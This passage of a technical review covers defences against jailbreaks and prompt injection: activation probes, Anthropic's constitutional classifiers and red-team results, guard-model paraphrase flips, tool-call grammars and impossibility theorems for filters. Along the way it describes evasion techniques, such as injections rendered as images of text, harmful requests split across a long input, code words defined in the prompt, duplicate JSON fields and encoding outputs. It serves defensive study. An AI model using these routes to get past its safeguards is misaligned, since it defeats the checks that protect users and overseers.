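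Jiang and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold or a running time. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) report both in *SALLIE*, where they retested HiddenDetect with LLaVA-1.6. They chose thresholds that allowed at most 0.1% false alarms on a separate validation set. At those thresholds, HiddenDetect caught none of 200 jailbreak pictures from FigStep, the collection behind FigImg, and about 9% of the prompt injections in pictures. It raised no false alarms on pictures and flagged about 2% of harmless typed prompts. It took roughly 77 milliseconds for typed input and 420 for pictures.

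Both sets of results can be right. If 15% of safe inputs scored above every unsafe one and the rest scored below, the AUROC would be 0.85, but a filter limited to 0.1% false alarms would detect no unsafe inputs. However, Azov and colleagues describe HiddenDetect as measuring distance from harmless examples, which does not match the original paper. They say they ran HiddenDetect's public code.

### SALLIE

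Azov and colleagues' detector, SALLIE, compares each new input with stored examples. The team ran about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs, including typed prompts and pictures, through a model and saved the residual stream at the last token of each. For a new input, SALLIE finds the most similar saved examples at each layer and calculates what share of them were malicious. Its score is the average of these shares over a range of layers. For example, if SALLIE used the five nearest examples at each of three layers, and four, three and five of them were malicious, the score would be (0.8 + 0.6 + 1) / 3 = 0.8.

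The test set had 1,513 typed inputs and 1,106 with pictures, and covered jailbreaks and prompt injections. The table shows results with settings chosen separately for each model. The times include a 1,000-token pass through the language model and the search for similar examples, but not the vision encoder.

| Model | Typed attacks caught | False alarms, typed | Picture attacks caught | False alarms, pictures | Time, typed / picture |
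|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.8% | 6.0% | 70.7% | 0% | 0.2 s / 1.2 s |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 65.7% | 0.5% | 100% | 10.7% | 0.7 s / 2.0 s |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 39.9% | 0.2% | 28.2% | 0% | 0.3 s / 0.5 s |

If an application already runs the model, the only extra computation is the search. The search took about a second for pictures on Gemma 3, but shortening the saved lists cut that to under 50 milliseconds with nearly the same accuracy.

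RCS-KCD, the closest rival that also uses activations, had a higher F1 than SALLIE on Phi-3.5 (0.91 against 0.87) but flagged 32% of harmless typed inputs. GPT-4.1 mini, which judged the inputs without access to activations, had the highest overall F1, 0.93. However, it missed 33% of the jailbreak pictures and 23% of the injections in pictures, all of which SALLIE caught on Phi-3.5. Using the model's activations therefore helped with pictures on one model, but gave no general advantage over a capable separate model.

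False alarms were also hard to predict. Azov and colleagues aimed for a rate of at most 0.1% on the validation set, but the rate for pictures on Phi-3.5 was 10.7% in the test. With more general settings and only the threshold adjusted, the check on the same model caught 97.5% of picture attacks with no false alarms among 460 harmless inputs. A builder could not have known beforehand which settings would do better, so a trial on the application's own traffic is essential.

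SALLIE needs access to a model's activations, which companies that sell models through an API do not normally give their customers. Azov and colleagues suggest running an open model in front of such a service, but they did not test this. The check would then use the open model's activations and lose the advantage of sharing the protected model's reading of the input.

### Anthropic's classifiers

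Anthropic can read its own models' activations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes on a model's activations performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a full system around such a probe, aimed at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

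The probe reads every layer and scores each token while the model is writing. It smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd score does not stop an answer. Training gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the probe can treat the harmless opening of a conversation as harmless even if the conversation later turns dangerous.

If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

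z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a score before σ turns it into a probability, like the 0.5 and −1.5 in the earlier example.

Reading activations that the model has already computed takes very little extra computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system would add about 1% to the computation used by Claude Opus 4.

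Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system classifies traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, so at most that share were false alarms. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.38%.

Hired testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness and no technique that worked on all eight target questions. Testing of an earlier system without a probe found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.75 serious weaknesses, so finding one is weak evidence that the newer system is more robust. The reduction in computing is much clearer, as the newer system needed about a fortieth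 as much.

The attacks in the paper are written in text, so extending these results to pictures is an inference. The design has since been used against other kinds of harm. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5's safeguards against cyberattacks also use a probe on all traffic, followed by a trained classifier.

Even a good check protects only the traffic it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026 that was unrelated to how the classifiers interpreted their input.

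### What the model does after the check

A probe at one layer and one token captures the model's interpretation only up to that point. The model continues interpreting the input in later layers and in every token it writes. Because r_M(x) depends on that whole process, a probe that reads the model's own activations can still miss part of r_M(x).

Results from all three teams support this. In tests by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, probes that read fewer layers always let more attacks through. Jiang and colleagues found that refusal signals peaked in later layers when a jailbreak came with a generated picture, perhaps because the model first had to combine the picture with the text.

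One of SALLIE's failures came from using only the last token's activations. The test included 140 prompt injections that Azov and colleagues had rendered as images of text. The Phi-3.5 version caught all of them, while the Gemma 3 version caught none. When the researchers averaged Gemma 3's activations over all positions instead, the detector caught 76%, so the activations did contain evidence that the last-token check had missed. But averaging also raised the false alarm rate on typed text above 80%, so it was not a general fix.

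Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, spread them over a long input, and rely on the model to put them together when it answers. Checks on the input missed these attacks, which often became detectable once the model began to answer.

Checking the output alone has the opposite weakness, because an answer can use code words that only the input explains. An answer about "food flavourings" looks harmless unless the check also reads the input, where the user gave that name to dangerous chemicals. Separate checks on input and output fail here for the same reason that separate checks on caption and picture failed on the skunk meme.

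Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the input while the model writes. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against separate input and output classifiers. That is about half the rate, but the exchange classifier used 50% more computing. The two systems protected different Claude models, though the researchers believed this made little difference.

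We infer that an exchange classifier that also received the user's photograph could catch the reply that directs the user to a lift in a burning building. It would cover the stages that an input probe misses, but would still have to judge the exchange correctly.

### Wrong verdicts without a second channel

Guard models can give opposite verdicts on two typed sentences that mean nearly the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

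Pinneri and Louizos had a language model reword answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and tested six guards on the rewordings. The table gives the percentage of original answers for which at least one rewording changed the guard's verdict. "Confidently unsafe" means the original answer had a safety score of 0.25 or less, and "confidently safe" means 0.75 or more.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | In between | Confidently safe |
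|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

The first column matters most for a filter, because it shows how often the guard would have passed a reworded version of an answer it had confidently labelled unsafe. The figures are rough, because they seem to come from small counts (5 out of 14 is 35.7%) and an answer with more rewordings has more chances to get a different label.

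Some flips may also reflect a real change of meaning. In a standard test, only 64% of the sentence pairs that the screening model labelled equivalent really were, and that share exceeded 90% only at a setting that rejected most true paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos therefore also wrote sets of refusals and agreements by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B usually scored the refusals as safe, but for some prompts its score dropped by more than 0.9 when the wording changed.

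The test used no pictures, OCR tools or resizers, so differences in channel or transformation cannot explain the flips. The test does not show whether a guard misunderstood a sentence or understood it and misjudged it. Either way, giving the guard the same input as the model would not have helped.

Training the guards to give rewordings similar scores reduced Llama Guard 3 8B's average flip rate from 44.5% to 24.7% and slightly improved its accuracy. In styles not used in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, the model changed its verdict on confidently safe answers more often than before (10.0%, up from 6.5%).

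These experiments tested separate guards. Wu and Wei's results show that errors also remain when a probe reads the model's own activations. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer, such as which branch of the military someone served in. With a million labelled examples, the error (1 − AUROC) fell roughly as

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the size of the Qwen2.5 model in billions of parameters. This gives about 0.10 for a model of 7 billion and 0.06 for one of 72 billion. More labels bring a probe closer to this floor but not below it, although a different kind of probe might have a lower floor. The researchers found the same pattern for policy violations, jailbreaks and prompt injections, with different constants.

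A builder can compensate for wrong verdicts by moving the threshold. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block some benign requests, and calls the extra strictness a "safety margin". A recogniser for balanced braces needs no such margin, because its verdicts are never uncertain.

### Shared blind spots

A check that relies on the model's activations can miss what the model itself fails to represent. This is harmless if, for example, the model cannot read a smudged sign. The check will miss the words too, but the model has no instruction to follow. The failure is dangerous when the model can carry out a request but does not represent it as harmful.

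HiddenDetect is especially exposed to this problem because it looks for signs of refusal, which provide the least evidence when the model is most likely to comply. Jiang and colleagues found that these signs were weaker in jailbreaks than in direct versions of the same requests, and that attacks succeeded more often when the signs appeared late.

A probe trained on examples of harm does not depend on refusal words, and *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* suggests that a model can represent danger without acting on it. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. Its tests with hired attackers support the combined system but do not show how well the probe would work alone.

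The natural remedy is to add a separate classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers.

In the deployed design, however, the second classifier receives only what the probe escalates. For the other 94.5% of traffic, the system misses whatever the probe misses. Lowering the escalation threshold would reduce this risk but require running the second classifier on more traffic. A builder could also send the second classifier a random sample of the remaining traffic, which would not block those requests in time but could reveal what the probe was missing.

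The external classifier also reintroduces a second reading of the input. Suppose the system blocks when the combined score is above 0, the probe gives 2, and the external classifier misreads the exchange and gives −3. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, so the exchange passes even though the probe, which shares the model's reading, flagged it. Blocking whenever either score is high would prevent this but raise more false alarms.

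## Checking tool calls and structured outputs instead

Checking a model's input requires predicting how a neural network will interpret a sentence or a picture. In their 2025 paper, von Hippel and Miyazono instead apply LangSec to the text a model sends to other software. That text has to follow a format a program can parse, so the format defines a formal language that a recogniser can enforce.

Some of this text is structured output, which follows a fixed format such as JSON, where data is stored as named values. Developers often build the parsers for these outputs piece by piece and don't isolate them from the main application. An attacker who can influence the model may be able to make it write malformed data that exploits a bug in the parser.

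The rest consists of tool calls, which the model uses to run programs that, for example, search a database or send an email. Old attacks still work through these tools. If a database tool runs any SQL the model writes, an attacker only has to get the model to write a harmful query. The paper recommends restricting the query to a safe, predefined sublanguage before running it, much as Hansen and Patterson did for login pages.

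To show how common these features are, von Hippel and Miyazono asked Maitai, a company that hosts and routes language models, to analyse its customers' traffic. About 21.2% of requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls. Few requests involved both, so roughly half used at least one. These figures come from a single service, whose customers may not be typical. The researchers' slides present them as shares of AI products rather than shares of requests.

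Their survey of industry practice is much weaker, as they acknowledge. It covered only five founders of startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. Four used structured outputs or specialised languages, but only one had developed a custom parser. This gives little support to the paper's concern about improvised parsers, though the sample is too small to refute it.

### A calendar tool with 120 valid calls

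Consider an assistant that can use one tool, which invites a colleague to a meeting. Its builder defines the valid calls with a small grammar:

- call → invite(day, hour, guest)
- day → Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri
- hour → 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16
- guest → ana | ben | chloe

This language contains 5 × 8 × 3 = 120 strings, so even a regular expression can recognise it exactly. The table shows how the check treats several requests.

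| Request | Call the model writes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Typed: "Invite Ana on Tuesday at two" | invite(Tue, 14, ana) | Accept |
| Photograph of a note with those words | invite(Tue, 14, ana) | Accept |
| Recording of those words | invite(Tue, 14, ana) | Accept |
| Photograph with small print naming an outsider | invite(Tue, 14, mallory) | Reject |
| Smudged note that the model misreads | invite(Thu, 14, ana) | Accept |

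Let c = M(x) be the call that the model writes for input x, and let V(c) be the verdict. The typed, photographed and spoken requests all produce the same c, and V takes only c as input, so all three get the same verdict. The check needs no OCR, resizer or speech recognition. Because it doesn't process the picture, it can't interpret it differently from the model. By inference, a fixed list of recipients would also have stopped the calendar theft that Trail of Bits demonstrated, however the software had resized the picture.

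As the last row shows, a check that ignores the input can guarantee that the call is one of the 120, but not that it is the one the user wanted.

*AgentTrustCI* (2026), which describes tests for AI agents, has a fixed-choice check that skips empty values, so the builder must separately require the field to have a value. Otherwise, the calendar check could pass a call with no guest, and some tools might treat the empty field as an invitation to everyone.

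### Where the permitted values come from

A fixed list is too restrictive for an assistant that emails new people every day. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) takes the permitted values from the user's request instead. The model plans its actions before it reads any emails or web pages. If an action would change something, ordinary code then allows it only when its recipient, amount or other critical value exactly matches one in the request.

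None of 13,935 attacks succeeded against this design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The 15 models tested completed 29.0% of their tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% without the defence. Most of the loss came from poor planning by small models. In a test with eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the researchers removed the code that checks values.

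The exact match works only if the request is text. If the user speaks or sends a photograph of a business card, software must first transcribe the name, and the transcript may differ from the model's reading. CapLite would then presumably lose the independence from channels that the fixed list provides. CapLite also trusts the user, so it doesn't protect against a user who wants to cause harm.

Letting a model write the rules is risky. Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, a defence in which the agent's own model writes a policy for each task, and attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn companies' written policies into rules for tool calls. Their automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that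 blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication. Hansen and Patterson's warning that a badly designed sublanguage protects nothing also applies to rules written by models.

### Generating only valid output

A developer can prevent invalid calls instead of rejecting them. A language model writes one token at a time, each time giving every token in its vocabulary a probability before choosing one. In grammar-constrained generation, a program tracks the output's position in the grammar and removes every token that could not continue a valid string. Von Hippel and Miyazono credit Willard and Louf with pioneering a version in which the model drives a machine with a stack.

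Suppose the model has written "invite(Tue, 14," and each name is a single token. It gives mallory a probability of 0.6, ana 0.3 and ben 0.1. The program removes mallory and rescales the others, so ana gets 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and ben gets 0.25. The call is now certain to be valid, but it will invite the wrong person. Rejecting the original call would have prevented the invitation and left a record of the attempt. A builder using constrained generation should therefore include a way for the model to decline, such as the output "none".

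The grammar also needs to match the task closely. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a test on 100 requests, each paired with a schema that specifies the fields the JSON output must contain. Grammars made from the individual schemas produced significantly better results than a general JSON grammar, which did better than no constraint. But the script that converted the schemas into grammars failed on some of them.

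*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) defines "true coverage" as constraints that permit every output the schema allows and no others. In LangSec terms, such constraints are sound and complete. A finite set of test outputs can only approximate true coverage. For the calendar tool, a tester could try all 120 valid calls but not all the invalid ones.

### What CBCL's proofs cover

*CBCL*, Hugo O'Connor's language for messages between agents, applies strict recognition to a whole protocol. A simple message is `(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")`. The language has eight core message types, such as tell, ask and reply. Agents can add new types by sending one another "dialects", which are also CBCL messages.

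CBCL requires every message to belong to a deterministic context-free language. A machine with a stack can recognise such a language by reading from left to right, with at most one possible move at each step, and the language has a grammar that gives every valid string exactly one parse tree. Combining two of these languages can produce one that is not deterministic. CBCL avoids this by starting each dialect message with the word "lang" and the dialect's name, which identify the grammar the parser should use.

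O'Connor proved 176 theorems with the proof checker Lean. The main results are:

- The parser halts on every input, with either a parsed expression or an error.
- The next step accepts an expression if and only if the grammar written in Lean counts it as a valid message.
- Dialects that pass the checks contain no definitions that expand into themselves, directly or through one another. They also declare resource limits within fixed maximums and leave the eight core types unchanged.
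- Adding a new dialect that passes the check on core types keeps the language deterministic context-free, provided that every dialect on the agent has a different name.

The second result starts from expressions that the parser has already built from raw characters. O'Connor also proved that these expressions are always well formed, and that a defined class of names and ten sample cases stay the same when written out and read back.

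Lean can produce a working parser from the proofs, but the version meant for practical use is a separate program written in Rust. O'Connor tested it against the Lean parser but did not prove it correct. The proofs also don't cover what a message means or what a tool does with it.

The paper argues that CBCL addresses the weakness behind prompt injection because its parser always separates instructions from message content. The parser does separate them, but the quoted part of a message can contain any sentence, and a language model that later reads that sentence may still follow an instruction in it.

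### Valid calls that cause harm

A tool call can satisfy every rule and still do damage. Yu and colleagues tested rules that allow a payment only to someone the user has named or already paid. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, these rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 trials, the agent sent the attacker's requested payment to someone the user had already paid instead, which the rules allowed.

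A similar problem affects agents that commit to a plan before reading outside content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that an attacker cannot add a tool to such a plan but can still change the inputs to the planned calls. CapLite prevents much of this by checking the critical values, but it leaves the text of messages unrestricted. An email to a permitted colleague could therefore contain a threat or a confidential file's contents.

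No useful grammar defines harmful free text. An assistant might also answer a photographed request for illicit advice without calling any tool, in which case a tool check would never run. AgentDojo includes an attack whose only goal is to put a particular sentence in the final answer, and Xu and colleagues state that CapLite does not defend against it. Yu and colleagues likewise exclude rules about what an agent may say. Applications that return free text still need output classifiers, which sometimes misjudge whether text is harmful.

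### When the check and the tool disagree

Moving the check to the tool call removes the need to match the model, but the check now has to match the tool. Suppose the model writes this JSON:

{"guest": "ana", "guest": "mallory"}

If a call repeats a field, and the check keeps the first value while the tool keeps the last, the check approves Ana but the tool invites Mallory. Android had the same fault with duplicate file names, and pickle file scanners failed for a similar reason. The check could reject duplicates. A more general fix is to parse the call once, build a new call from the approved values, and send only that to the tool, as a traffic normaliser would.

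Code between the check and the tool can also modify a value that has already been checked. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, J. Peter Brady and Sean Smith presented a method for deciding where a program needs to check its data again. A value needs a new check only if a function has modified it. In the calendar example, if a function expanded "ana" into an email address, the program would need to check the address too.

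### Data and commands in one path

Strict recognition may work for tool calls, but the security researcher Bruce Schneier argues in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) that it can't be used earlier, to keep instructions apart from the material that current language models are reading. He compares these models to the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried voices and control signals on the same line, so anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could make free calls. AT&T could change the tones, but the weakness remained until a new system moved the signals to a separate channel.

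Language models also receive commands and data together, and Schneier counts commands hidden in images and videos as part of this problem. Developers cannot simply separate the two, as the telephone network did, because much of a model's usefulness comes from letting data change what it does. For example, a user may photograph a handwritten to-do list and ask the assistant to carry it out, and then the words in the picture are meant as instructions.

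In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database can treat a password purely as data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from everything before it. David C therefore recommends using ordinary code to limit the system's actions, a recommendation that supports checking tool calls.

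The problem may not be permanent. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan call prompt injection unsolvable, but later say that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel could be made immune. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes separating instructions from data inside the model by representing the same token differently in each. The application has to identify which is which beforehand, and that is difficult with the photographed to-do list.

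A more convincing reply is to divide the work between two models. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let one model read untrusted text but take no actions. A second model takes the actions, and the first can send it only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The second model never sees the untrusted text, so it cannot follow an instruction hidden there. The researchers also limit the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could encode a sentence.

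They tested this on a calendar assistant that arranges meetings by email. The reading model reduced each email thread to a list of permitted time slots. The separation cut the share of conversations in which attackers obtained private calendar details from 63% to zero. The assistant's success at scheduling meetings was almost unchanged, at 91% with the separation and 90% without it. Presumably the same design could handle a photographed note, because the acting model would still receive only time slots.

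The separation lowers performance much more when a task depends on free text. For an agent that fixes software bugs, it reduced the attack success rate from 98.9% to 0% but also cut the share of bugs fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%. An attacker can also still cause the reading model to select a false value, such as a time when the sender is not free.

Jacob and colleagues trust the user's own request and give it to the acting model as ordinary text, so the separation does nothing against a user who directly asks for something harmful.

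## What can be proved about matching a filter to a model

The calendar grammar defines only 120 strings, so a builder can compare it with another grammar of that size by listing the strings each one accepts. Most input languages are infinite, and whether an algorithm can compare two grammars for them depends on the kind of grammar and on what counts as agreement.

### Same strings or same trees

Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they define the same set of strings. They are strongly equivalent if they also give every string a parse tree of the same shape.

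The main results concern context-free grammars, in which each rule replaces one symbol regardless of what surrounds it. Such a grammar can describe balanced braces, for example. Weak equivalence, whether two grammars accept the same strings, is undecidable for context-free grammars, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every pair. A program can try strings in order of length until it finds one that only one of the grammars accepts, but if the grammars accept the same strings, it never stops.

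Weak equivalence is decidable for deterministic context-free grammars, the class CBCL restricts its messages to. Ali and Smith note that this decidability was apparently not proved until 1997. According to Sassaman and colleagues, PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL all use grammars of this class.

Removing ambiguity from a grammar does not always make it deterministic, although Sassaman and colleagues write that it does. Even-length strings that read the same in both directions, such as abba, have an unambiguous grammar, but a deterministic machine reading from left to right cannot detect when it has reached the middle.

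For soundness, the safe language only has to contain the filter's language, not equal it. Sassaman and colleagues point out that no algorithm can check containment for every pair of deterministic grammars. An algorithm can check it if either language is regular (definable by a regular expression), so builders have a practical reason to keep at least one of them regular.

The two calculators that give different answers for 8-3-2 show why weak equivalence is the wrong test for parser differentials. In the table, E stands for an expression and n for any digit.

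| | Grouping from the left | Grouping from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | E → E - n, E → n | E → n - E, E → n |
| 8-3-2 with its tree in brackets | [[[8]-3]-2] | [8-[3-[2]]] |
| Result | 3 | 7 |

The two grammars accept exactly the same strings, so they are weakly equivalent, but they are not strongly equivalent. The brackets come from putting a pair around the right-hand side of every rule in each grammar, so that each string shows its own tree.

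Ali and Smith point out that two grammars are strongly equivalent exactly when their bracketed versions are weakly equivalent. Bracketed grammars are always deterministic, so an algorithm can compare them. Strong equivalence is therefore decidable for all context-free grammars, including nondeterministic ones, for which weak equivalence is undecidable. Strong equivalence is stricter but easier to decide because the brackets mark the structure that an algorithm would otherwise have to search for.

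This test is sometimes too strict. It treats the calculators as different on 8-3, because one parses it as [[8]-3] and the other as [8-[3]], although both return 5. It can also miss real differences, because plain brackets record a tree's shape but not its labels. If one parser labeled a field as the sender and another labeled it as the recipient, the test would find no difference. It would also miss the GitLab case, where the trees matched and only their meaning differed.

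The test requires a written grammar for each parser, and Ali and Smith leave applying it to real parsers to future work. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, Zephyr Lucas, Prashant Anantharaman and Sean Smith took a step towards this by sorting real data formats into a larger hierarchy of language classes.

### A picture has finitely many values

These undecidability results depend on an unlimited supply of inputs, and a network with a fixed input size does not have one. LLaVA-1.5 works on pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255. The number of possible pictures is

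256^(336 × 336 × 3) = 256^338,688 ≈ 10^815,642

An algorithm can therefore decide, in principle, whether two image classifiers always agree by running both on every picture. This method is impractical because a computer that tested a billion billion pictures a second would need about 10^815,624 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

Real parsers are finite too, since computers have limited memory. For ordinary software, undecidability is a warning that no general method exists for comparing programs, but specific pairs may still be easy to compare.

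Resizers are such a case. Most of them compute each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones. Rounding aside, two of these resizers agree on every picture exactly when their weights are the same. In the earlier row of eight grey pixels, one program gave the first four pixels weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and another gave each of them ¼. We can tell that the programs differ by comparing those weights, without testing any pictures.

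### Comparing small networks exactly

Neural networks also have some structure that an algorithm can use. A common component called a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For every number x,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

A network with these two ReLUs therefore computes the same function as one that copies its input. One can prove this by checking the case where x is negative and the case where it is not. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases.

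An efficient algorithm can check whether two ReLU networks compute the same function if each has only one hidden layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the problem is coNP-complete for networks with two or more hidden layers. An input on which the networks differ is quick to verify, but no algorithm can quickly settle every case unless P = NP.

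Large inputs make the problem harder. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies whether a network ever outputs anything other than zero. Checking whether two networks are equivalent amounts to asking this about their difference. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Under that assumption, the exponent in the running time for networks with three or more layers must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs. Even LLaVA-1.5's small images have 338,688 input values.

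Some cases are easier. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives an efficient test for three-layer networks that have a bottleneck in their layer sizes and no special coincidences among their weights. Without either condition, the problem is hard again.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies several related questions by difficulty. Checking that a network's output reveals nothing about a private part of its input is exactly as hard as checking equivalence, and existing equivalence checkers can do it unmodified. Determining whether a network contains a backdoor trigger is harder, under standard assumptions. These are worst-case results, but some verifiers always reach the right answer given enough time, and an annual competition compares them.

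Language models read text of varying length, so the argument from counting pictures does not apply to them. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied an idealised version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This version stores numbers with fixed precision and accepts or rejects text of any length. It can recognise only some regular languages, so LangSec would count it as a weak machine.

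The problem is difficult because a small transformer can express so much. An equivalent machine with a fixed memory may need a number of states that grows like 2^(2^n), where n is the transformer's size. When n is 10, that is about 10^308 states. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that equivalence is decidable for these transformers but, under standard assumptions, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

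*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) gives "equal power" an exact meaning under a slightly different idealisation. In this idealisation, transformers with k layers recognise exactly the languages definable by formulas of depth k in a certain logic, and greater depth adds new languages. By inference, if a filter and a model both fitted this description and the filter had fewer layers, the model could recognise some languages that the filter could not.

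### No specification for the right reading

Suppose someone could compare a filter and a model on every picture, and found a smudged sign that the filter reads as "open" and the model reads as "oven". There is no specification for reading smudged signs that would settle which is wrong, whereas a programmer can usually check the PNG specification when two PNG decoders disagree.

The filter has to match the model's reading of the input, even when that reading is wrong. Only the model's weights define that reading, and they do not store it in a form that anyone can compare with a transcript. Before testing for equivalence, a builder therefore has to choose a common form for both readings, such as a transcript from each system.

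The set of harmful readings, H, also has no specification. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who works on the limits of filters, told Quanta Magazine in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that "human values seem to be a moving target". The theorems about filters avoid this problem by assuming that someone has already defined what is harmful.

### Judging text by its meaning

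A filter may be unable to enforce even a perfectly defined policy without mistakes. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied Rice's theorem to filters that judge text by its meaning. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Language models can read and write programs, so no filter can correctly judge every such program by what it would do. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not technically apply to real systems, which have limited inputs, outputs and memory.

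They therefore proved a second result for outputs of limited length. It has three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer using any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know a code that the filter does not.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden in any code that its recipient can read.

Under these assumptions, the filter must forbid every output or none, because any harmless-looking text could stand for forbidden text. In LangSec terms, the user is another parser, whose grammar the filter does not have, though this comparison is an inference.

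The strict result depends mostly on the third assumption, which requires the filter to block "good morning" merely because the phrase might be code for something else. Few builders would accept such a rule. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the result does not cover checks that use the input and output together, and that they did not consider checks on a model's internal representations.

A user can also evade a filter without codes by requesting acceptable pieces in different conversations and combining them afterwards. A filter that judges each conversation alone cannot detect this, though the user has to know how the pieces fit together.

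*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) establishes when a guard can perfectly enforce a policy on outputs. A guard is exact if it is sound and complete, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce every possible string, an exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden, because an exact guard would itself be such an algorithm. If no such algorithm exists, every guard misjudges infinitely many strings.

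| Policy | Can an exact guard exist? |
|---|---|
| Block any text containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| Block every false statement of arithmetic and no true one | No |
| Block every program that would take a harmful action when run | No |
| Enforce any fixed policy on outputs of limited length | Yes, but no general method can build it for every length |
| Stop harmful actions as a program attempts them | Yes, if a monitor can see and stop every action |

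The theorem rules out a general method for building exact guards, but an exact guard could still exist for any given commercial model because these models limit the length of their answers. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for any policy that forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can tell from a guard's code whether it is sound.

The last row of the table supports checking tool calls, as long as the action itself is harmful. If the harm is in the wording of an email, the monitor has to judge the text, and the original problem returns.

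*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guardrails between an AI agent and a computer. It adds that no finite blacklist can cover every program with a given type of dangerous behaviour, because there are infinitely many such programs.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Sassaman and colleagues require a recogniser to be at least as powerful as the language it checks. In the closest theorem about AI filters, power means computing time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, considered a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's weights. To rule out filters that block everything, they required the filter to accept nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent ones.

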